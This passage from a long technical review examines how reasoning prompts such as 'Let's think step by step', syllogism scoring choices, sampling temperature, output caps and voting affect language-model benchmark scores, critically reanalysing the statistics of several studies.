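The same mechanism would explain an odd result in *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024), which repeated the search with smaller models. With one version of the instructions to the proposing model, the winning phrase for Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, was "Now, let's try another problem:", with an accuracy of 10.4%. That phrase naturally leads to a new problem rather than a solution to the old one.

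Even with the best version of those instructions, OPRO often lost to the phrase it was meant to improve on:

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | Phrase found by OPRO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | "The correlation is present" | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | "Let's think about" | 31.2% |
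| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | "The correlation is present" | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | A long appeal for "utmost precision" | 76.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models are too weak to improve their own prompts. They may be right, but the 70B model did worse than the 7B one, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The trigger phrase "The correlation is present" is unrelated to school arithmetic, yet it raised the smallest Llama's score by 5.6 points and lowered the largest's by 11.4.

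APE's phrase also did not transfer reliably to other models. With PaLM 2-L it scored 58.8% on GSM8K, 13 points below "Let's think step by step." With text-bison, a related Google model that had received instruction training, it was slightly ahead, 65.6% to 64.4%. In APE's earlier experiments on other tasks, instructions found with text-davinci-002 worked much worse on the original GPT-3, and those found with GPT-3 worked much worse on text-davinci-002.

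Phrases transferred better to other tests when the model stayed the same. "Take a deep breath" came from a search on GSM8K, but with PaLM 2-L it also beat "Let's think step by step." on MultiArith, 95.3% to 85.7%, and on AQUA-RAT, 54.3% to 44.9%. All three are mathematics tests, so these results are little evidence about other subjects.

### Ten phrases, six models, six tests

Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested transfer more broadly. They compared direct questions with nine reasoning prompts, including APE's phrase and "Let's think step by step". The 198 multiple-choice questions, 33 from each of six tests, covered common sense, science and medicine. Six models answered every question under all ten conditions at temperature 0, giving 11,880 responses.

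Because the number of answer options varied, the researchers reported Krippendorff's alpha instead of accuracy. Alpha measures agreement with the answer key and corrects for guessing, so a score of 0 means chance level and 1 means every answer is right.

| Model | No phrase | "Let's think step by step" | APE's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
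| text-davinci-003 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Command-XL | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The 95% intervals extend 0.06 to 0.1 on either side of each score. APE's phrase had its largest lead over "Let's think step by step" with text-davinci-002, the model the search had found it for. With GPT-4 it ranked first of the ten, but a lead of 0.03 on 198 questions could easily be due to chance. With Flan-T5-XXL, asking directly worked better than either phrase.

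Averaged over the six models in Hebenstreit et al., APE's phrase scored 0.53, "Let's think step by step" 0.51 and no phrase 0.49, with overlapping intervals. The best average, 0.54, came from a prompt to rephrase the question first. Hebenstreit et al. describe the gains from reasoning prompts as robust across models and tests, which is too generous given these small differences. For these questions, the choice of phrase mattered far less than the choice of model or test: scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 across phrases, 0.32 to 0.78 across models and 0.21 to 0.83 across tests.

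Differences on single tests were larger. On StrategyQA, "Let's think step by step" scored 0.46 and APE's phrase scored 0.32, while on OpenBookQA, a science test, APE's phrase led by 0.74 to 0.61. The phrase's position in the prompt could also matter. With text-davinci-002, APE's phrase scored 0.53 after the question and 0.33 before it. This casts some doubt on one of OPRO's smaller successes. With text-bison, OPRO's phrase beat "Let's think step by step." by 4 points, but OPRO's phrase came after the question and the older one came before it.

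In the article's *Review History* at PeerJ, one reviewer thought the output cap of 512 tokens might be too low for hard questions and for prompts that ask the model to revise its answer, and wondered whether the cap rather than the prompt had caused some errors. According to the published article, only 80 responses (0.7%) reached the cap, mainly because smaller models repeated themselves or one prompt asked for a dialogue between a professor and a student. In the second round of review, the reviewer still considered 512 tokens far too few for more complicated strategies, such as iterative prompting.

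Since 80 responses were truncated, the objection mostly fails for the study as a whole. It could still partly apply to the dialogue prompt, which had the lowest average score. If nearly all the truncated responses came from that prompt, they would make up almost 7% of its 1,188 runs.

### Which words do the work

Another reviewer asked whether a paraphrase of any of the prompts would have done better, which Hebenstreit et al. left to future research. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) studied this by changing one word at a time. They had GPT-4 replace each word in a phrase with a synonym or a related word, and they also tried leaving the word out. For example, "breath" in "Take a deep breath" became "pause". After they removed versions that were ungrammatical or too far from the original, they had about nine per word.

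A model then answered 150 questions from each test with the original phrase and with every altered version. A word's ZIP score is the average percentage of answers that changed when that word was altered. Because the models ran at temperature 0.5, some answers change even when the phrase stays the same, so the researchers also repeated the original phrase and called a word important only if altering it had a significantly larger effect. To check the method, they tested it on 20 prompts whose key word is known, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the method found the key word in 18 of them.

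These are the results for "Let's think step-by-step" with the same model:

| Test | Accuracy | Most important word | ZIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 68.3% | "step-by-step" | 28.4 |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | "step-by-step" | 5.8 |
| Big Bench | 96.9% | "think" | 3.8 |

"Step-by-step" mattered most on the two mathematics tests, and "think" mattered most on the Big Bench questions, which the researchers class as common-sense reasoning. Other models depended on different words. On AQUA-RAT, "Let's" mattered most for Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, two open-weight models.

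A word with a high score affects the answers but doesn't necessarily improve them. One AQUA-RAT problem asks for the total cost of 4 dozen apples and bananas. With the full "Take a deep breath" phrase, GPT-4o mini counted 24 of each and got 168 rupees. With "step-by-step" removed, it counted 48 of each and got 336, the answer in the key.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also found that ZIP scores rise as accuracy falls, with correlations stronger than −0.99, and concluded that prompts have more influence on harder tasks. The evidence is thin because each correlation is based on three tests, and the one for "Let's think step-by-step" is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064).

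The pattern could also arise if the words had no effect. Suppose a model has a 68% chance of getting each AQUA-RAT question right. If it were run twice with the same phrase, one run would be right and the other wrong on 43% of the questions. At the accuracies for GSM8K and Big Bench, the figures would be 15% and 6%. Real disagreement would be lower, because models get some questions right every time and others wrong every time, but the order of the three benchmarks would probably be the same. A fairer measure would subtract the disagreement between repeated runs of the original phrase. The researchers had already collected those runs for their significance test.

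## A syllogism study that varied all three settings

The searches for better trigger phrases mostly kept the temperature and output cap fixed. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues varied all three in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023, revised 2024). They were studying whether language models make the same logical mistakes as people, and they varied the settings to check that their results did not depend on one set of choices.

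### Sixty-four pairs of premises

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. One pair in the study is "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists". It follows that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. Most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% of human answers to this pair were correct.

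Each premise uses one of four quantifiers ("all", "some", "no" or "some are not") and can put its two terms in either order, which makes eight forms per premise and 64 types of syllogism. A conclusion linking artists and chemists also has eight possible forms, and "nothing follows" is the ninth answer option. At least one of the eight conclusions follows for 27 of the types, and "nothing follows" is the right answer for the other 37. One of those 37 is "All artists are bakers" and "Some chemists are bakers", where the chemists who bake may or may not be artists.

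The human answers came from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people responded once to each type of syllogism. For the models, Eisape and colleagues made 30 sets of three nouns with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They tested four sizes of PaLM 2, none of which had been instruction-tuned.

The prompt listed the nine options in random order, gave the premises and ended with "Let's think this through, step by step", which is similar to the 2022 phrase. The model then wrote 75 tokens at temperature 0.5. It generated 30 responses for each type and set of nouns, or 57,600 per model. A program searched each response for the wording of the options and discarded responses that contained none of them. The most frequent conclusion counted as the model's answer. On the 27 types with a valid conclusion, the largest model scored about 80% and people about 50%.

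### Eight of 36 combinations

Computing power was limited, so the robustness check covered only PaLM 2 XS, the second-smallest model, with 12 responses per item instead of 30. Eisape and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values tested | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Let's think this through, step by step"; "Think logically"; no trigger phrase; a reworded prompt | Temperature 0.5, cap 50 |
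| Temperature | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | Step-by-step prompt, cap 50 |
| Output cap (tokens) | 50, 75, 100 | Step-by-step prompt, temperature 0.5 |

The reworded prompt told the model to copy the options exactly. After the premises, it added that sometimes no conclusion is valid and that the model should then output "nothing follows".

The four prompts produced broadly similar patterns, with the step-by-step version moderately ahead. Accuracy was also largely stable across temperatures and length caps, so longer caps added little, if anything. The appendix plots these results without stating the accuracies, which makes it hard to judge whether the step-by-step prompt's lead is larger than the noise. Eisape and colleagues also chose that prompt after trying alternatives, so selection may have slightly inflated its score.

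Removing the trigger phrase probably mattered much less than in the 2022 experiments because PaLM 2 XS still had 50 tokens to fill without it and could use them to reason. In 2022, the prompt without a trigger phrase pushed the model to answer immediately.

The temperatures were far enough apart to change single-token probabilities noticeably. In the earlier two-token example, the likelier token's probability falls from 0.98 at temperature 0.25 to 0.79 at 0.75. But the range includes neither greedy decoding nor temperature 1. The largest output cap was only twice the smallest, whereas the steep part of Verma's GSM8K sweep covered a factor of four, from 128 to 512 tokens.

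The check covered eight of the 36 possible combinations of four prompts, three temperatures and three token caps. Changing one setting at a time would miss interactions between settings. For example, a prompt that encourages longer reasoning might do worse with a cap of 50 tokens but better with a cap of 100. The check also left out the largest model, which produced the study's main result and may respond differently to the settings.

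### How the scoring could hide an effect

Taking the most frequent answer can hide much of what temperature does to single responses. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the model responds 12 times independently. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote comes out as follows:

| Chance that one response is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
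| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 80% | 99% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% |

If a higher temperature cut the chance of a right response from 90% to 80%, the vote's accuracy would fall by only about one point. A fall from 60% to 50% would lower it by 25 points, so voting magnifies changes on questions where the two answers are almost equally likely. PaLM 2 was consistently wrong on particular types, which suggests that many questions were not close and that voting mostly reduced the effect of temperature. This is an inference from the design, since there is no comparison with scores without voting.

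The strength of the evidence from the stable scores also depends on how responses were pooled, which the paper leaves unclear. The methods section describes a vote over repeated responses to a syllogism, while the appendix describes a vote that also pools the noun sets. With the larger vote, each type would get a single answer, and one changed answer would move accuracy on the 27 types by 3.7 points. Another passage defines accuracy as the share of valid conclusions among all responses. If the robustness check used that definition without voting first, pooling did not reduce any effect of temperature, and the stable scores are better evidence that temperature made little difference.

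The study discarded responses that reached the output cap before stating a conclusion, so truncation did not count as an error. If six of 12 responses stop too early, four give the right conclusion and two give a wrong one, the vote is correct, but a program that marked unfinished responses wrong would record an accuracy of 33%. The responses that finish within 50 tokens may also come disproportionately from easy questions. A short cap could therefore cause many responses to be discarded and still leave the reported accuracy almost unchanged.

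A typo in the prompts printed in the appendix may also have caused some responses to be lost. The list of conclusions has "some are chemists not artists" instead of "some chemists are not artists". If the prompts given to the model had the same typo and the model copied it, the program might not have recognized the answer. "Some chemists are not artists" is the only correct conclusion for 8 of the 27 types. The typo is in all four prompts, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

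In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 newer models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. They tested every combination of four prompting strategies and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and found no significant effect of temperature (p = 0.152). They attribute this to voting. At temperature 0 each model answered once, but at the higher temperatures it answered up to ten times and the majority answer was used. The experiment therefore compared a single greedy answer with a vote, and it gives little evidence of how often a single sampled answer would be right.

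A step-by-step instruction also made no significant net difference. Of 6,720 paired results, 389 were correct only with the plain prompt and 374 only with the step-by-step one, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.26. But both prompts ended with an instruction to answer with exactly one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Some models may therefore have written no chain of thought, in which case the comparison tested the instruction without the reasoning it was meant to produce.

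### The missing answer

With the step-by-step prompt, PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows". Its accuracy was around 0% on the 37 syllogism types where that is the correct answer, and Eisape and colleagues left those types out of most of their analyses. A model that scores 80% on the other 27 types and zero on these 37 has an overall accuracy of about 34%.

People do better than that. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites pooled results from six older studies, in which people answered 44.6% of the valid types and 41.0% of the others correctly, or 42.5% over all 64. The participants and materials differ from those in the PaLM 2 comparison, but the largest model seems to be more logical than people only on questions that have a valid conclusion.

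Before choosing the step-by-step method, Eisape and colleagues had tried two others. One scored all nine options without letting the model write anything, and it did much worse. The other showed the model the premises with one conclusion at a time and asked whether that conclusion was valid. For each of the words "valid" and "invalid", a program calculated how much the prompt raised the word's probability:

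$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(w)$$

Subtracting the second term corrects for how common the word is without the prompt. The program then converted the two scores into a probability of "valid". If none of the eight conclusions had a probability above 50%, the program recorded "nothing follows".

Of the three methods, only this yes-or-no method produced "nothing follows" for a substantial share of the syllogisms. The model gave that answer by rejecting eight conclusions one by one, so it never had to write the words. The chain-of-thought method was the most accurate on the 27 types with a valid conclusion, so neither method was best for the whole test.

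Part of the improvement could come from a general tendency to answer "invalid". A model that rejected every conclusion would get all 37 of these types right, which make up 58% of the full set, without using any logic. The model wasn't rejecting everything, since the yes-or-no method also clearly beat the nine-option scoring on the valid types. But its success on the 37 types doesn't establish that it recognized each one as inconclusive.

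The robustness check could not have revealed any of this. It varied the prompt, temperature and output-length cap only for the chain-of-thought method, and scored only the 27 syllogism types with a valid conclusion. The reworded prompt was meant to encourage the answer "nothing follows", but that answer is always wrong for those 27 types.

### Why models avoided "nothing follows"

The matching program may also be partly responsible. A response such as "we cannot conclude anything" expresses the right answer, but it contains none of the nine options, so the program would have discarded it. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a method that lost fewer answers. They tested open-weight models with greedy decoding and a similar trigger phrase. They let each model reason for 50 or 70 tokens and then, as Kojima and colleagues had, prompted it for a final answer, even if the reasoning was unfinished.

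| Model | Instruction training | Valid types | "Nothing follows" types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | No | 53.7% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Yes | 42.2% | 8.1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | No | 70.7% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Yes | 78.2% | 30.3% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | No | 58.9% | 10.3% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Yes | 54.4% | 32.5% |

The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it included at least one right conclusion. The models still rarely chose "nothing follows", so discarded responses and random sampling are unlikely to be the main cause.

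The errors fit better with a simple habit that psychologists call the atmosphere effect, which is matching the conclusion to the wording of the premises. If either premise contains "some", the conclusion does too, and if either is negative, the conclusion is negative. This habit always produces a conclusion, never "nothing follows". It predicted 83% of the mistakes that LLaMA-3 8B made on the 37 inconclusive types before instruction training.

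That model's accuracy on these questions stayed near 1% even with five solved examples of the same type. Training it on syllogisms with made-up words raised its accuracy to 97%. The low scores therefore reflected what the model had learned to do with such questions, which further training could change.

In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) object to drawing conclusions about reasoning from models without instruction training, citing the PaLM 2 study as one example. Such a model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation can be wrong, as when a textbook presents a common mistake. To illustrate this, they gave 13 models premises like "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". Most of the models usually continued with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, and completed the valid version of the argument in the same mechanical way.

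The objection has some force here, because "nothing follows" is an unusual way to continue after "therefore". Instruction training raised LLaMA-3 8B from 0.8% to 30.3% on the inconclusive types, which fits the idea that the untrained model was not answering the question. But the trained model still got more than two thirds of them wrong, so the objection does not explain the whole problem.

### Newer models and a disputed answer key

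Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty, at least when they only have to judge a given conclusion. Six of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested scored above 95%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026), however, GPT-5 judged every syllogism correctly when the terms were long random strings but gave wrong explanations for 25 of its verdicts.

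With models this accurate, the answer key becomes a source of error. The conclusion that some chemists are not artists follows only if at least one baker exists. In traditional logic, "All bakers are chemists" implies that there are bakers, while in modern logic the sentence is true even if there are none. The count of 27 valid types depends on the traditional reading. Under the modern one, the correct answer for five of them, including the one about artists and bakers, would change to "nothing follows".

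*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge syllogisms by traditional or modern logic. It used 24 forms of argument that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 of which are valid in modern logic. GPT-5 scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5% by the traditional one, the scores a model would get by accepting exactly those 15 forms.

The choice of answer key can reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. On English syllogisms about things that exist, turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode lowered its score from 85.5% to 64.8% by the traditional key but raised it from 69.6% to 97.7% by the modern key. Zang and colleagues found that a trigger phrase like "Let's think step by step" moved models with reasoning mode off part of the way towards the modern reading. A trigger phrase could therefore lower a syllogism score by changing how the model interprets "all",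 even if the model's logic is no worse.

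## Temperature sweeps, from ordinary to reasoning models

Neither syllogism study settles how temperature affects a single answer. Eisape and colleagues tested temperatures only up to 0.75, and Poddar and colleagues compared one greedy answer with a vote among several. Renze and Guven (2024) tested this directly in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* and found no significant difference between temperatures 0 and 1. Later sweeps on newer models, including reasoning models, have had less uniform results.

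### Nine ordinary models

Renze and Guven drew 100 multiple-choice questions from each of ten sets, covering subjects such as science, law, medicine and mathematics, and made a smaller exam with ten questions from each set. Models answered every question ten times at each temperature, after seeing one worked example. Because of the cost, the researchers tested only GPT-3.5 on the 1,000-question exam. They tested the other eight models on the smaller exam, using a step-by-step prompt and temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. GPT-3.5 also answered the smaller exam with four other prompts, including one for the answer letter alone.

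Accuracy stayed roughly level across this range. For GPT-3.5 on the large exam, the p-value was 0.403, so differences at least this large would arise about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text rapidly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

The temperature formula explains why the collapse is so sudden. At any point in a text, most tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense as the next one. Suppose there are 100,000 such tokens and the one sensible token scores 20 higher than each of them. At temperature 1, the chance of drawing a senseless token is 0.02% per step, so about 2% of 100-token answers would contain at least one. At 1.2, the chance is 0.6% per step, and 44% of answers would contain one. At 1.6, it is 27% per step, and almost every answer would.

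For temperatures below 1, the sweep is weaker evidence that temperature has no effect than its high p-values suggest. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether average ranks differ between temperatures. The test assumes that each temperature had its own set of questions. If that were true and temperature had no effect, the test statistic would average about 10. For seven of the nine models it was between 1.7 and 3.8, because the same easy and hard questions appeared at every temperature and made the groups unusually alike. A paired test could have detected smaller differences.

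GPT-3.5's results weakly suggest that temperature has an effect. Its statistic was 2.0 on the small exam and 10.4 on the large one, and adding questions should not raise it if temperature has no effect.

On two of the ten subjects, a set of law-school logic puzzles and SAT mathematics, GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures even though its average accuracy stayed similar. At temperature 0, a model tends to give the same answer all ten times, so it usually scores either 0 or 10 on a question. Suppose it scores 10 on one question and 0 on three others, and at temperature 1 scores 2 or 3 on all four, again totaling 10. The average has not changed, but three of the four questions now rank higher, and the significance test is sensitive to that.

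### Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad problems

Reasoning models write far more text per answer, so temperature could matter more for them. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1, an xAI model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. They used problems from AMO-Bench, a set of original problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. At each temperature, the model answered every problem four times, once for each combination of reasoning on or off and with or without the instruction "Solve this step by step".

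| Temperature | Correct, reasoning off (of 78) | Correct, reasoning on (of 78) | Correct, total (of 156) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 42 | 49 | 31.4% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 44 | 50 | 32.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 43 | 50 | 32.1% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 43 | 46 | 29.5% |

The best and worst temperatures are only four correct answers apart, which is too few to support Salah and Muneer's conclusion that accuracy peaks at moderate temperatures. No set of question-by-question results could make that gap statistically significant. In the most favorable case, four responses were right only at the better temperature and none only at the worse one. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven 12.5% of the time, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. A temperature of 0.4 beat greedy decoding by one answer.

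The advice on prompts has the same weakness. With reasoning on at temperature 0.7, the model solved 23 problems with the plain prompt and 20 with the step-by-step prompt. At temperature 1.0, it solved 20 with the plain prompt and 23 with the step-by-step prompt. Salah and Muneer suggest that the instruction interferes with the model's own reasoning at moderate temperatures and keeps it coherent at high ones, but a gap of three problems could be due to chance.

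They also report that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. The multiplier grew because the number of correct answers without reasoning fell from 7 to 3, while the number with reasoning rose only from 42 to 43. Two more correct answers without reasoning at temperature 1 would have reduced the multiplier to 8.6. Checking every response by hand changed overall accuracy more than temperature did, raising it from 22–24% to 29–32%.

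### Writing simulations and recalling facts

A larger sweep, in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026), did find clear effects. It tested six open-weight models at 12 temperatures between 0 and 1. Each task was to write Python code that simulates a mechanical system, such as a Newton's cradle with given masses and lengths. A full run had 1,000 tasks, made up of 50 kinds with 20 sets of random parameters each.

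Temperature barely affected two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The other four models did worse as it rose, at least without reasoning. The largest fall was for ministral-3, from 54% to 42%. If the 1,000 tasks were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.2 points. The true figure may be higher, because the tasks are variations on 50 templates, but scores at the temperatures in between also trend downward.

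The type of output may explain why these models' scores fell when those in the 2024 sweep did not. Here, a program had to run, connect the right parts and match the reference in every parameter, so one wrong token could make it fail. A multiple-choice answer can still be correct even if the reasoning before it contains a clumsy sentence.

One of the four models, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, scored higher as temperature rose when Gerstmayr and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from "low" to "medium". They call it common knowledge that reasoning models do better at higher temperatures, but their sweep includes only this one example. The low setting still allows some reasoning, so the comparison is between less and more reasoning.

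Their belief also affected how Gerstmayr and colleagues measured the benefit of reasoning. They ran models at temperature 0 without reasoning and at the default temperature, usually around 1, with it. The success rate of qwen3.5:27b fell from 81.1% to 76.7% when reasoning was on, but either the reasoning or the temperature could have caused the drop.

Temperature seems to have very little effect on factual recall. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. An answer counted as complete if it gave both versions and contained no errors. Four open-weight models answered every question at temperatures 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or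 five questions, and no change was significant (McNemar's test, p ≥ 0.53).

This design is much better than comparing separate averages, though it does not prove that the two temperatures are equivalent. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences, the 95% intervals would extend about two points either way. The result also provides little evidence about arithmetic or logic, because a model that doesn't know the second date can't work it out, however long it reasons.

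### How greedy decoding can trap a long response

Greedy decoding risks repetition loops in long responses. A model sometimes starts repeating a passage, and each repetition tends to make the next one more likely. Greedy decoding continues the loop as long as another repetition is the most likely continuation, often until the response reaches the output cap.

Sampling can let a model leave a repetition loop. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of leaving the loop at each token at temperature 1. At 0.6, the temperature formula reduces this to about 0.05%, but the model would still have a 99% chance of leaving within 10,000 tokens. Real loops are harder to escape, because the chance of leaving shrinks as the repetition goes on.

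*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) measured how often compressed versions of Qwen3 loop. These versions store each weight in 2 bits instead of 16, so they need less memory but are less reliable. A response counted as looping if a 20-token sequence appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. Responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens.

| Model (2-bit) | Temperature | Looping | Reached the cap | Average tokens | Accuracy |
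|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 | 17.2% |

The accuracies at temperature 0.6 match those reported for MATH-500, so the test probably had 500 questions. With 500 questions, the number of the 32B model's responses that reached the cap fell from 131 to 66. This drop is significant no matter how many questions reached the cap in both runs, because McNemar's statistic is at least 20. The accuracy gain of 22 questions is less certain. It is significant only if at most 114 answers switched between correct and incorrect, and Alimaskina and colleagues ran each setting once.

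Temperature affected scores largely through response length. The 32B model's average response was shorter at temperature 0.6 than at 0 because fewer responses ran to the token cap. The responses that finished were longer, averaging about 2,500 tokens at temperature 0 and 3,600 at 0.6 if the cap was 32,000 tokens.

Although 65 fewer responses hit the cap, only 22 more answers were correct. Some of the responses that escaped a loop were presumably still wrong. Others may have been marked correct even when they looped, because the model sometimes writes an answer before it starts looping, then keeps checking or restating it. The marking program could still find that answer in the unfinished text.

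A 2-bit model is an extreme case. At full precision and temperature 0.6, Qwen3-32B scored 93.0% on MATH-500, far above either result here. A higher temperature hardly helped the compressed 8B model. But loops are also a concern for uncompressed reasoning models. According to Salah and Muneer, DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition.

The recall experiment suggests that looping at temperature 0 depends on the task. Pan and colleagues counted failed generations as wrong answers, so widespread looping at temperature 0 would have raised the failure rate. That rate was lower at temperature 0 than at 1 for three of the four models, and 0.9 points higher for the fourth. Questions about birth dates probably require much less reasoning than competition mathematics, so a loop has fewer chances to start.

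### One answer, a vote, or any of many

The scores so far count each response separately. Testers also combine several responses to the same question, either by taking a vote, as in the syllogism studies, or by checking whether at least one is right. The second measure is called pass@K, where K is the number of responses. It is useful in practice when a program can check the answers, for example by running code against a set of tests.

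Temperature can change these measures without changing single-answer accuracy. Suppose a model always solves one question and never solves another at a low temperature, but solves each question half the time at a higher temperature. Single-answer accuracy is 50% in both cases. With ten responses per question, the average chance that at least one is right is still 50% at the low temperature but 99.9% at the higher one.

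Voting lies somewhere in between. At the low temperature, the vote also gets one question right and one wrong. At the higher temperature, the right answer usually wins both votes if the errors are scattered over many different answers, but has only an even chance in each vote if the errors are all the same tempting wrong answer.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested this with four small Qwen3 models on mathematics, programming and questions about what characters in a story believe. They generated 1,024 responses per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy response. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, which agrees with Renze and Guven. But which hard questions a model solved at least once depended on the temperature. Pooling the responses from all temperatures raised the share of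 questions solved by an average of 7.3 percentage points over the 1,024 responses at 0.6 alone.

The pooled set contains about twelve times as many responses, so some of that gain could come from extra attempts. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts at one temperature on AIME 2025. After they excluded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, the extra attempts solved no additional problems. This is good evidence that temperature itself contributes to the gain, though the check covers only one model and 30 problems.

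Their example of a problem that needs a particular temperature is less convincing. The task was to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail about 14% of the time. With a dozen temperatures and many hard problems, chance alone would produce some patterns like this.

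Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 responses per question at each. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved it, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. Otherwise the rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. For some easy questions, this peak came at a temperature just above zero, perhaps because a little randomness was enough to move the model off its initial wrong answer.

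These patterns help explain how a temperature sweep can show a flat average. As the temperature rises from 0, a model becomes less accurate on the questions it solved with greedy decoding and more accurate on some of the others. If the losses and gains roughly cancel, the average stays level even though the chance of success has changed on many individual questions.

Orly and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide K attempts among temperatures. For at least some values of K, it did about 10% better than any given fixed temperature. Much of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the model will almost certainly solve a question it gets right half the time and almost certainly fail one it gets right once in 10,000 attempts, so the choice of temperature matters mainly for questions with a success rate around one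 in ten. With 1,000 attempts, it matters mainly for harder questions, whose best temperature may be different.

A compromise temperature often works well even when two questions have different best temperatures. Suppose each question has a 2% success rate at its own best temperature, almost none at the other's, and 1.5% at a temperature in between. With 100 attempts at the compromise, the model has a 78% chance of solving each question. Splitting the attempts equally between the two best temperatures gives each question only 50 useful attempts and a 64% chance. Orly and colleagues show that splitting is better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise.

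Wu and colleagues measured the 7.3-point gain by comparing their pooled responses with responses at a fixed temperature of 0.6, which they had not tuned for 1,024 attempts. A better single temperature might have recovered part of the difference.

### Repeating a run at temperature 0

Renze and Guven recommend temperature 0 for problem solving because it makes results as reproducible as possible without lowering accuracy. But a hosted model's answers can still vary a great deal at temperature 0. In one test from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. It did not produce the same text all ten times for any question, and it gave the same answer every time for only half of them.

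The same researchers ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the speed optimizations that hosted services use, and its output was repeatable. They suspect that batching causes the variation in hosted systems, but they could not inspect those systems to confirm it.

Longer outputs were less stable in their tests, which suggests that reasoning models' outputs will be harder to reproduce. Suppose a rounding error can change one token in 10,000 because another token is almost equally likely. A 100-token answer would have a 1% chance of diverging between runs, and a 10,000-token chain of thought would have a 63% chance. A sweep that includes temperature 0 therefore needs repeated runs at that setting too, or researchers may mistake one unusual run for an effect of greedy decoding.

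### Models that accept no temperature

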